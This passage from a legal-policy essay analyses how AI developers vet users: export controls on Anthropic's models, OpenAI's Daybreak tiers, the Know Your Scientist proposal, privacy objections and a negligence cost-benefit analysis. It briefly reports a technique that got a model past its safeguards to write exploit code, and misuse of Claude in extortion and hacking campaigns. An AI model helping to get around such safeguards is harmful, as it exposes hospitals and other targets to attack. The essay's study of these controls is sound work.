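
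Congress has been slower. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access directly, and it defines that access to include access "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". Including negligent access would bring export law closer to tort law. But the Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November, and it was not among the three chip measures named in Maggie Eastland's December report on what would go into the annual defense bill, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

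### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organizations working on cyberdefense. Three days later, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

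Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which required a license before Anthropic exported either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). That included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Commerce often sends this kind of letter to chip companies, privately telling a single firm that it needs a license.

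Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The company therefore suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

A technique for getting around the model's safeguards prompted the order. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same code, but this claim rests on the company's own testing. It also says that government researchers tested its safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases but causes more refusals of harmless requests.

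On June 26 Commerce let a list of named organizations use Mythos 5 again, after assessing what its letter called the "diversion risks" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)).

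To keep its American customers, Anthropic would have needed to check each user's immigration status as well as their passport, because lawful permanent residents with foreign passports don't count as foreign persons under the EAR. Business accounts would have been even harder to screen. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that a company using the model inside its own software might have had to work out which employees with access to the model were foreign nationals.

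The episode is also poor evidence that identity checks find dangerous people. Commerce was worried about what the model could do, and the order applied equally to a Canadian dentist and a military hacker.

### Is answering a question an export?

Commerce's legal theory relied on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology and on a regulation about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use those grounds against every foreign person, regardless of country.

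A more basic objection is that the user of a hosted model never receives the model. The EAR treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer, without seeing the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that as a release.

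Commerce could answer that a determined user can copy much of what a model does through distillation, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the replies. Anthropic has complained of Chinese companies doing this. The essay responds that the EAR exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the rule on releases inside the United States, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

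Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested instead that particular answers would count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to make a controlled item. This seems more plausible, since the user does receive the answer. But it would cover only some answers, and Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole.

The critics have the better reading of the existing rules, particularly because BIS's own advice on cloud software still stood. The Remote Access Security Act slightly supports that reading, since the House evidently thought BIS needed new powers, but a bill passed by only one chamber is weak evidence of what current law means. Legion Legaltech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order set aside. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

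### Could a victim use a broken export rule?

Export penalties go to the government. The Export Control Reform Act gives injured people no express right to sue, and courts have been unwilling to infer one from similar laws. In *Israel Aircraft Industries v. Sanwa Business Credit* (1994), a federal appeals court refused to infer one from the foreign-boycott provisions of an earlier export statute.

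Suppose a developer gives a foreign user access to a restricted model without the required license. He uses it to shut down a hospital's equipment, and a patient dies. Her family might plead negligence per se, but they would have to show that the export rule was meant to protect patients from this kind of harm. Congress wrote the statute to serve national security and foreign policy. A license requirement based on nationality is also only loosely connected to the death, because an American with the same plan could have used the model without a license.

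The family would have a stronger argument if the attacker worked for a foreign military intelligence service. Commerce cited that danger in its letter to Anthropic, and a national-security rule might be expected to prevent an attack on an American hospital. But a court could hold that the rule protects the country as a whole, and the family would still need to show that the developer owed the patient a duty of care.

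Victims have begun to bring ordinary negligence claims over diverted technology. In December 2025, Ukrainian civilians sued Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and the distributor Mouser in Texas, alleging that the companies carelessly let their chips reach Russian missiles and drones. An entrustment claim on these facts would face the difficulty that defeated the plaintiffs in *Hamilton*, unless the victims could show what a company knew about a particular reseller.

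The facts behind an export violation may help a victim more than the violation itself does. If a developer's staff noticed that a customer's stated business was false and gave him access anyway, that could help show "reason to know" under § 390, whether or not BIS ever opened a case.

### Red flags or full identification

Of the two models for AI access, the exporters' rule is much closer to negligent entrustment. It does not require suppliers to question most customers. It also corrects two weaknesses in the tort by requiring a supplier to ask about any warning sign it sees and forbidding it to keep itself ignorant deliberately. Under such a rule, a chatbot company would not have to ask for a passport from someone who wants recipes, but it could not tell its reviewers to skip the worst conversations.

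It is hard to decide what information has reached an AI developer. An exporter gets an order and perhaps a few emails, and a person usually reads them. A developer's servers receive every word that every user types. If all of that counts as information that "comes to your firm", a red-flag rule becomes a duty to monitor every user. If only what an employee has read counts, a developer could avoid the duty by employing very few reviewers, which looks like self-blinding. A legislature that borrowed the exporters' rule would have to decide what counts. It could reasonably choose whatever the developer's own classifiers have flagged, and require the developer to run classifiers.

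BIS's red flags also depend heavily on mismatches between the product and the buyer. Checking for mismatches would work tolerably well for business customers. A tutoring company that sends thousands of requests about breaking into hospital networks is a mismatch, as is a bakery that orders lasers. The check works badly for individuals, because a member of the public might plausibly ask almost any question.

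Identifying customers makes a refusal last, which a red-flag rule cannot do. If a developer asked for documents only after flagging someone, that person could sign up again under a false name. To catch them, the developer would probably have to check every new user, or at least everyone who wants the most dangerous capabilities.

The November 2026 rule on data centers combines the two approaches. A supplier must ask about the data center's customers when enough computing power is involved, and can otherwise rely on the ordinary red flags. A similar combination would probably suit AI models better than either approach alone, but the threshold would have to depend on what a model can help someone do, which is harder to measure than a chip's processing power.

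## What checks do AI developers make on users now?

OpenAI and Anthropic already voluntarily run a rough version of that combination. Most people can open an ordinary account with little more than an email address, while the functions most useful to a hacker require identity documents and approval. The strictest checks are nearly all for cybersecurity, so they would have done little about someone like Van Rootselaar, who used an ordinary ChatGPT account.

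### Who has to show identification

OpenAI started checking its business customers in April 2025. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that a company could unlock advanced models after someone showed a government ID on its behalf, and that each ID could verify only one organization. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester guessed that OpenAI wanted to keep out malicious developers and tie each developer to a single client.

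OpenAI now asks businesses for verification when they want access to certain products, models or programs. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says that a business may have to give its legal name, address, registration number and intended use, and that OpenAI may compare this information with official records. The person applying must photograph an original ID and sometimes take a selfie. A business that fails keeps the access it already had, and OpenAI's staff cannot manually overturn the result.

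This is close to what a bank does when it opens a company account. But OpenAI was verifying organizations, not their individual users, according to Avivah Litan, an analyst at Gartner (IT Brew, 2025).

Ordinary ChatGPT users rarely face a check. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says that the company "occasionally" asks for a government ID to confirm that a user is eligible. One person can verify only one account or organization, which could stop a banned user from returning with the same documents, but only if OpenAI asks for documents when he signs up again.

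Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identification in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company may ask when someone tries to use certain capabilities, or as part of a routine or safety check. The user shows a physical ID and may have to take a live selfie. A business also gives its address and registration number. Persona, an identity-checking company that OpenAI also uses, collects the documents.

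In June, Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman said the ID provisions in the company's new privacy policy applied to a small group of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned. He said the provisions let these users appeal instead of losing their accounts, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). Used this way, the ID check resembles the exporters' red-flag rule and, like that rule, is weak against banned users who return under new names. ID Tech's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that Anthropic has not disclosed what share of its users it checks.

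### What happens after sign-up

Once a user has an account, both companies rely on classifiers, human reviewers and account bans. Anthropic may close an account for repeated violations even if the user has passed an identity check, and the user can then appeal to its safety staff.

OpenAI can block a dangerous request in two ways. Separate software may screen the request and stop it, slow it down or send it to a different model. If the request gets through, the model may refuse it, because OpenAI trained it to. The company can switch off the screening software for a customer it trusts, but it generally has to train a different version of the model to change what the model refuses.

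OpenAI relies on a matching system to keep banned users out, and that system missed Van Rootselaar's second account. Verified names and documents would be better data for such a system than email addresses. Anthropic can look up a user's records through Persona, although it promises to use them only to confirm the person's identity. According to SC Media, its privacy policy also mentions enforcing the terms of service and investigating fraud, which seems to cover checking whether a new customer has had an account before.

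### Extra access for security work

A hospital's security team and a criminal gang may ask a model for the same thing, such as a way into the hospital's network. If the model refuses both, the security team gets no help fixing the weakness. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Developers have responded by deciding which users may make such requests.

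OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI later added levels for customers willing to do more to prove they were defenders. In August, OpenAI reorganized the program under the name Daybreak, with two main tiers. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on general models for defensive work, such as reviewing code or analyzing malware. Daybreak Red adds models trained for cybersecurity, which can help with advanced attacks on systems the customer has permission to test.

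The tiers differ greatly in what they let users do. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5 percent of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0 percent with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0 percent. The previous cyber model completed 57.3 percent, and security researchers had complained about its refusals.

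These figures measure how often a model responds, not how well OpenAI chooses the people it responds to. They do suggest that the decision to approve a company for Red matters most to a potential victim, because a wrong approval there removes nearly all the refusals in this test. Wrongly approving someone for Blue changes little about how the model responds to the most dangerous requests.

OpenAI has been more cautious with GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. When it released Astra in September 2026, it gave the full cyber functions only to a small group of testers who protect critical infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and that OpenAI would not name the companies in it. By the end of November, organizations with Red approval could also get fewer refusals on Astra. Most Blue users still got the standard safeguards, and a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra,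 relaxed them only for requests made with Red access.

Another model, GPT-6 Cyber, followed on November 5. OpenAI rated it "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its framework, according to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*. Red approval alone does not give customers access to this model, and OpenAI at first approved only some Red customers to use it. Officials told reporters that the model would check in with OpenAI more often when a request involved high-risk behavior, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

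Anthropic similarly separated Claude Fable 5 from the less restricted Claude Mythos 5. A Fable user cannot turn Fable into Mythos by changing a setting, so Anthropic makes its main decision about a customer before that customer types anything.

### An applicant's route through Daybreak

Suppose a small hospital hires a freelance tester to look for weaknesses in its network, and GPT-6 Sol keeps refusing to help her. To qualify for Daybreak Blue as an individual, she must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and live in a region where OpenAI offers the program.

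An applicant must turn on a stricter login setting and register two secure ways to sign in before OpenAI will check their identity. At least one must be a physical security key, and a passkey saved on a phone doesn't meet the physical key requirement. The key makes it much harder for a criminal to take over an account that OpenAI has already approved. OpenAI first announced a September 1 deadline for this rule, but its help page later gave existing users until October 1.

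She then shows her government ID to Persona. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI also runs know-your-customer checks and considers signals such as the health of her device. It may also ask about her skills and the defensive work she plans to do. OpenAI says it considers her identity, the risk, the intended use and how much she could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Paying customers are not guaranteed approval.

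The tester may use Daybreak only on systems that she owns or has explicit permission to test. But OpenAI's published steps for individuals don't include asking the hospital whether it hired her. If she lied about being hired, OpenAI would have her correct name but a false reason for her access.

If OpenAI approves her, she must still turn on Daybreak in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, or select Daybreak through the API. GPT-6 Sol will then refuse her less often, but Astra will behave as before. Requests that look offensive, abusive or too ambiguous may still fail. She cannot apply for Red, which OpenAI reserves for approved organizations, with a few exceptions. She also cannot resell her access or build it into a product for clients.

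She can lose approval if she disables the login protection or no longer has a qualifying key. She keeps her ChatGPT account and her chats, but restoring her Daybreak access requires another identity check and another review. OpenAI warns that its support staff cannot override a failed verification.

Under OpenAI's published terms for businesses, a company applying for the same program also guarantees that its application is true and agrees to report any important change. It must tell OpenAI immediately if it reasonably suspects that someone has used its access without authorization. OpenAI can suspend the company at its "sole discretion", without a refund.

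These promises give OpenAI more information than it has about an ordinary user. OpenAI knows the stated purpose and can notice when the work no longer matches that purpose, as the clerk noticed when a bakery ordered lasers. A company that reports a stolen login also gives OpenAI a specific warning. The company must cover OpenAI's costs if an outsider brings a claim over use that broke the terms. That promise determines which firm finally pays, but it does not prevent a victim from suing OpenAI.

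### Google, Meta, xAI and open weights

Google and Microsoft leave more of the job to their business customers. IT Brew notes that Google gives companies administrative controls for its Gemini app, and that Microsoft lets companies set permissions for the OpenAI models it hosts. Microsoft's system connects to a company's existing system for employee accounts. An employer can therefore decide which staff may use a model, though it can also give everyone access. OpenAI's organization check does not control access for individual staff.

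Since November 2024, Google DeepMind has given the weights of AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, only to academic researchers who request them for noncommercial work. Scientists can also use a version on Google's servers without receiving the weights.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, suggested in its 2025 risk framework that it might offer a future model's full functions only to trusted parties, partners and government agencies. That is a possible tier, and much less specific than Daybreak's rules.

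In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers it had approved, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly. Meta later let many more people download its Llama models if they filled in a short form and accepted a license. The form may at least record who downloaded a copy.

Other open-weight developers, such as DeepSeek in China, let people download models without applying. OpenAI did the same with its gpt-oss models in August 2025, after concluding from tests that malicious retraining would not make them highly dangerous. The checks therefore depend more on the model than on the developer. The same company may ask one user for a passport and a hardware key while knowing nothing about another who runs one of its weaker models at home.

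The table compares the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who can use it | What the developer checks | What it unlocks | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's organization verification | Businesses that want certain products or models | Business records, an ID, sometimes a selfie | Some advanced models and features | Does not identify the business's own users |
| Anthropic's identity check | Users whom Anthropic selects, including some with flagged accounts | An ID, sometimes a selfie, and business details | Certain capabilities, or a way to appeal | Anthropic has not disclosed how many users it checks |
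| Daybreak Blue | Approved adults and organizations | Identity, purpose and, for individuals, a hardware key | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models | Usually no reduced refusals on Astra |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organizations | A review of the organization and its legal promises | Fewer refusals on Astra, and access to GPT-5.6-Cyber | GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |
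| Claude Mythos 5 | A small group of cyberdefense organizations | Anthropic selects the organizations | Fewer safeguards than Fable 5 | The general public cannot use it |
| AlphaFold 3 weights | Academic researchers | A request for access | A copy of the model | Noncommercial use only |
| gpt-oss | Anyone | Nothing | A copy of the model | OpenAI cannot recall it |

### Vouching for biologists

Developers have done less to vet biologists than to vet security researchers. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI announced a special access program that would give vetted customers in biodefense and the life sciences a less restricted model. Anthropic had allowed for similar exemptions when it tightened its biological safeguards in May 2025.

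*Know Your Scientist*, by Feldman and colleagues, goes further. It proposes that universities vouch for researchers who use specialized tools to design proteins or genomes. Software can compare a new protein with those of known pathogens, but a truly new design may not resemble any of them, and nobody can yet predict reliably from a sequence whether it would be harmful. Feldman and colleagues therefore want the company hosting the tool to look first at the person using it.

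In the first tier, a researcher applies through her institution, which confirms her identity, role and purpose. The host keeps a list of institutions it trusts and sets stricter requirements for more dangerous tools. It might accept many universities for a small protein model but only those with strong oversight for a model that can design a whole genome. It would refuse anyone on a government sanctions list or convicted under the biological weapons laws.

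The second tier screens what the tool produces. A researcher working on an influenza vaccine will generate sequences that look like influenza. The software flags them, a reviewer sees that they match her stated purpose, and she carries on. If someone who said he was studying mitochondrial genomes generates the same sequences, the reviewer investigates further, and the host can freeze the results in the meantime.

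The third tier is a check for patterns over months, such as repeated flags or work that departs from the declared project. A person must review the case before the host suspends anyone. Hosts would also share a list of users they had removed, so that a banned researcher could not move to a competitor.

The proposal splits the knowledge required for an entrustment claim between the university and the host. The university knows the scientist but sees little of what she does with the tool, while the host sees her designs but may never have met her. Feldman and colleagues regard this as a reason to share responsibility. The split could also leave each institution with only some of the warning signs, so the arrangement depends on the host telling the university about flags and the university telling the host about misconduct.

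Universities are a sensible choice because they already oversee dangerous laboratory work. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls access to certain pathogens and toxins, the government screens people and sets the rules, and laboratories control daily access. Most protein designs also need laboratory work before they can hurt anyone. Feldman and colleagues argue that asking for an affiliation therefore places little burden on genuine scientists.

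That is less convincing for an independent scientist. The proposal lets an institution sponsor an outsider, but it also treats a refusal to sponsor as a sign of risk. A university might refuse because it has never heard of her or does not want the paperwork. With the shared list, a mistaken ban by one host could shut her out of every major tool, and the proposal leaves appeals to the individual hosts.

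Feldman and colleagues concede that a government could set up a front institution and that a patient insider could stay below the thresholds. The scheme also fails if anyone can download the tool, so they argue that the tools it covers must stay closed. They call anti-money-laundering rules a "proven model", but those rules seem to stop little criminal money. A small group of biologists may still be easier to vet than a bank's customers, because a university usually knows its staff personally.

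They do not propose the same treatment for general-purpose chatbots, which have legitimate uses for a large part of the population.

### Evidence on how well the checks work

In February 2026, Anthropic reported the largest published failure of account controls. It said that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through distillation, although Anthropic did not offer Claude in China. The accounts had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude, an average of over 600 each.

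The distillation happened before Anthropic started asking for passports in April, so it shows the weakness of ordinary sign-ups but does not test the newer checks. Distillation also takes an enormous number of messages, which leave a pattern that software can find, whereas a person planning a shooting may need only one account and a few conversations.

Companies' reports show that their monitoring detects misuse late. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude in a campaign to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort money from them. In November it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese government had used Claude against about 30 targets and broken into a few. Anthropic closed the accounts in both cases, but only after the attacks had begun. According to UA.News, OpenAI said more recently that attempts to misuse its models had increased.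 The increase could mean more attackers, better detection or both, because a company can count only the misuse it finds.

OpenAI has admitted to an error in Daybreak's verification. It told some individual Blue users that it had corrected a "technical issue" and was removing their access, and it invited them to reapply. It apologized, but did not say in the notice how many accounts were affected or what had gone wrong, so we can't tell whether anyone unsuitable gained access. The episode shows that a developer can recheck people after approving them.

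Verification also rejects people it should probably accept. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Organization could not be verified*, a customer paying $200 said they had tried a passport, a driver's license and a national ID without success. The error message was about an expired session, so the cause may have been a faulty link rather than the documents. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens.

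Outside testing has focused on the models. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, an earlier cyber model, to American and British government institutes to examine its abilities and safeguards. Such tests can show whether the model refuses dangerous requests, but not whether OpenAI would give access to a dangerous applicant. Nobody seems to have published an experiment like *Global Shell Games*, in which researchers posed as risky customers to see which firms would ask for identification. Until someone does, the main evidence on customer verification will come from the companies that carry it out.

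### Privacy and the people left out

Ordinary users have objected mostly to providing images of their faces. TechRadar reported in April that some Claude users feared Anthropic would keep their data or use it for other purposes. Anthropic replied that it does not train models on identity documents, asks only for what it needs, and leaves the ID and selfie with Persona. It shares the data only with its fraud-prevention partners, except where the law requires it to share more widely.

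Anthropic now faces a class action in Illinois, where the law requires businesses to tell people how long they will keep biometric data. Sostav's *Claude обвинили в незаконном сборе биометрических данных пользователей* reports that José Enrique Ortiz Colón uploaded his driver's license to recover his account, after which Anthropic took his picture through his device's camera. He alleges that Anthropic never told him when it would delete the data. On its help page, Anthropic says it sets rules on how long to keep the data, but it doesn't give a period. Illinois residents had earlier sued over Grok, accusing xAI of collecting facial-recognition data without written consent.

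*A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, makes the broadest case against compulsory identification. Its main objection is that the law would make developers keep detailed records of which companies were testing which systems, and anyone who stole those records would have a list of targets. Researchers and journalists might also stop asking how attacks work if they expected officials to read their questions, or might switch to foreign and open-weight models that no American developer can monitor.

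Cato also doubts that the checks would catch the right people. It expects honest firms to describe their work truthfully and criminals to lie, so the system would filter for "candor, more so than criminality". The criticism is fair for forms that rely on the applicant's own account, including the one the hospital's tester completed. It is less persuasive for checks that require documents, which at least make it harder for a banned user to return. Cato itself accepts identification when a developer gives a few partners early access to its most capable systems, which is close to what Anthropic did with Mythos.

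Identity checks can also exclude people because of their location or nationality. OpenAI accepts IDs only from countries on its list. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a user on its developer forum asked whether a Russian ID would disqualify someone who lived elsewhere. UA.News' *Claude began requiring passports from users in Russia and blocking their accounts* relays complaints from Russian passport holders who say Anthropic blocked them after they verified their identity, although they lived in countries where it offers Claude. Others reported passing with Russian driver's licenses. These are users' own reports, and Anthropic has not explained the decisions, but a scientist who left Russia years ago would have good reason to worry about being blocked.

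Security researchers complain that the tiers hold back defenders while attackers use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Some think the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage, The Vanguard USA reports, citing TechCrunch. OpenAI responds that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, and that it is working to bring reduced refusals on Astra to Blue users. Independent researchers still have no regular way to apply for Red, though OpenAI can give individuals access by exception.

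## Would current access controls set the standard of care?

OpenAI requires a government ID and a hardware key from anyone who applies for Daybreak Blue, while DeepSeek lets people download its models without applying. Suppose a developer that asks its users nothing supplies a criminal with a model as good at hacking as OpenAI's. He uses it to shut down a hospital's equipment, and a patient dies. The patient's family could argue that the developer was careless because OpenAI would have checked the man first. That argument adds little to a claim under § 390, which depends on what the developer already had reason to know about him. It could decide a claim under § 308 or for ordinary negligence, where the jury may ask what a careful developer would have done to find out about him.

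The standard of care is the level of care that negligence law requires. A practice can become part of it because the industry follows it, because it prevents more harm than it costs, or because a rule requires it.

### Tugs without radios

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* towed strings of coal barges up the coast from Norfolk, Virginia, toward New York. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, a shelter, at about midnight on March 8, in fair weather. A gale rose the next day, and each tug lost the last barge in its string. A few hours before the tugs passed the shelter, the weather bureau had broadcast a forecast of fresh to strong winds, but neither captain heard it because the only radios on board were the captains' own and did not work. Four other tows had taken shelter that afternoon after an earlier, milder forecast.

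Only one line supplied its tugs with radios. Writing for a federal appeals court in *The Tj Hooper*, Hand (1932) still held an owner that had not done so liable. He accepted that reasonable care is usually what most people in a trade do, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, so courts must make the final decision. A good radio cost little, was reasonably reliable, and gave a captain warnings he could get in no other way.

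Hand gave weight to the fact that some owners had thought radios necessary, but he also found no custom either way, and he spent most of the passage on what a radio cost and what it could prevent. The case shouldn't be read as letting one careful firm set the rule for everyone else, because the one line's practice mainly showed that the precaution was practical.

Similarly, under Section 13 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, following a custom is evidence of care, and departing from it in a way that increases the risk is evidence of negligence, but neither is conclusive.

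### Do a few developers make a custom?

Developers do not customarily check identity for ordinary chatbot accounts, so a victim could not correctly argue that every careful developer requires proof of identity.

The plaintiff would have a stronger argument from custom if the case involved a model built for hacking. OpenAI and Anthropic both control who may use their least restricted cyber models, though in different ways. A jury could not find a custom of requiring hardware keys from these practices, but it could find that both companies learn who is asking before they relax the safeguards. Section 13 refers to "others in like circumstances", so the comparison would be with developers of similarly capable models. There are very few of those, and a practice shared by two out of three or four may count as a custom.

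In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) expects the leading firms' practices to become a benchmark for the rest of the industry. He sees this as a danger to open-weight models, because a developer can always guard a closed model better than an open one. He therefore predicts that any liability rule would in practice hold open developers liable however careful they had been.

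His claim goes too far, because a jury is supposed to weigh the benefits of publishing weights as well as the risks. But he would be right if a judge told the jury only to compare an open developer with Daybreak, since nobody can apply Daybreak's controls to weights that people have already downloaded.

Evidence of industry custom also helps a plaintiff only if the court finds that the defendant owed a duty of care. In *Flores*, evidence of what other rental companies did could not help the parents because a statute already set how much checking was enough. No statute sets that for AI developers, so evidence of what competitors do has a better chance of reaching a jury.

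### Putting a price on care

Fifteen years after the tugboat case, Hand expressed his reasoning as a formula in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944, a barge carrying government flour lay at the end of a pier while the employee responsible for watching it was ashore. A towing crew trying to move the barge to another dock accidentally set it adrift, and it sank. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone on board.

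Under the formula in Casebriefs' *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the injury (L).

Suppose a barge left alone for a day has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $100,000 of damage. A careful owner would spend up to $1,000 that day to remove the risk, or up to $500 on a watchman who would prevent only half of such accidents. Courts seldom have such exact figures, and jurors don't usually do the arithmetic, but the formula describes what they are weighing. It also explains why Hand thought radios were such an easy case. Radios were cheap, and requiring them didn't keep innocent sailors off their ships.

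Identity checks harm some people who were never dangerous. A scientist may lose a tool she needs because of her passport, and a company's test of its own network may stall. The burden of the checks therefore has to include this harm.

### Everyone, or only the applicants

Every figure in the next example is invented. Nobody has published the real rates.

Suppose a developer screens all of its 1.2 billion users, of whom 1 in 10 million is dangerous. The screen catches 90 percent of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others. Each check costs $5, and each false flag costs $2,000 in lost work, lost business and staff time. A second developer screens only the 20,000 people who apply for a restricted cyber model, of whom 1 in 10,000 is dangerous. Its screen catches only half of the dangerous applicants and refuses 5 percent of the harmless ones.

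| | Screening every user | Screening applicants only |
|---|---|---|
| People checked | 1.2 billion | 20,000 |
| Dangerous people among them | 120 | 2 |
| Dangerous people caught | 108 | 1 |
| Harmless people flagged or refused | About 1.2 million | About 1,000 |
| Cost of the checks | $6 billion | $100,000 |
| Cost of the mistakes | $2.4 billion | $2 million |
| Total cost | $8.4 billion | $2.1 million |
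| Cost for each dangerous person caught | About $78 million | $2.1 million |

In the first column, about one flag in 11,000 is correct. A screen that correctly clears 99.9 percent of harmless people can still be wrong nearly every time it flags someone, because so many of the people it screens are harmless.

Under Hand's formula, screening everyone is justified only if catching a dangerous customer averts at least $78 million of harm on average. The average attack must cause even more harm than that, because some dangerous people never attack anyone, and others will find another model if they are refused this one. If refusing service prevents an attack in one case out of ten, the average attack has to cause $780 million of harm. At $10 million per death, another invented figure, that is 78 deaths. The restricted tier is justified if the average attack would cause $21 million of harm, and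 shutting down a hospital might easily cost that much.

Screening applicants costs $105 per person, compared with $7 for ordinary users, and misses half of the dangerous people it is meant to catch. It is more cost-effective than screening ordinary users only because dangerous people are a thousand times more common among applicants.

That assumption is the most open to challenge. If the applicants were no more dangerous than the public, a developer would spend $2.1 billion screening them for each dangerous person it caught. The two programs cost the same per dangerous person caught when about 1 applicant in 370,000 is dangerous. It seems reasonable to think criminals are overrepresented among people who want a hacking model, but a visible check may also deter them from applying, which is a benefit the table doesn't count.

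The case against screening everyone depends on how much harm a dangerous user can do. Suppose an ordinary account gave access to a model that could help make a biological weapon, and each dangerous user had a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion of harm that a refusal would have prevented. Refusing each dangerous user would then prevent an expected $100 million of harm, and even the $8.4 billion program would pass a cost-benefit test. A developer could avoid most of that expense by putting the biological capability in a restricted tier and leaving ordinary uses, such as recipes and homework, unscreened.

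Even under this arithmetic, a developer has no excuse for failing to check for people it has already banned. Comparing a new account with a list of closed ones costs very little, and someone whom reviewers removed over violence is much more likely to be dangerous than a random new user. A reviewer could check each match before the account is refused, which would protect people who share a name with a banned user. Gebala, the injured Tumbler Ridge student, therefore has a much stronger argument under the formula about Van Rootselaar's second account than about her first. OpenAI already had a matching system, so a jury would consider whether a better one was worth the small extra cost.

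### What the written rules ask for

Developers themselves have written the most detailed rules on screening users, such as Daybreak's terms. But a company's own policy does not define the legal minimum. In *Kitchen*, the appeals court objected to a jury instruction that treated a breach of K-Mart's policy as evidence of negligence. Courts in some other states let juries consider a company's internal rules as one piece of evidence among others.

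California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, according to *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill. The act does not require developers to verify anyone's identity, and a developer must screen users under it only if it committed to doing so in its framework.

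The framework must also describe how the developer takes account of national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", according to the legislative digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). This could help a victim prove a custom. If several developers publish frameworks that describe vetting the users of cyber models, she could cite those instead of piecing together their practices from help pages and press reports.

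But SB 53 addresses catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Tumbler Ridge attack fell below these thresholds. A framework could fully comply with the act without any provision for a teenager who describes shooting people.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows much the same approach. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but they do not have to identify their users.

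The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models comes closer. Developers sign it voluntarily, and its safety chapter calls for a framework covering the most serious risks. The chapter lists limiting API access to vetted users as one example of a safeguard, but signatories may choose other measures that control the risk. The code would not bind an American court, but a victim could use it to show that experts thought vetting practical.

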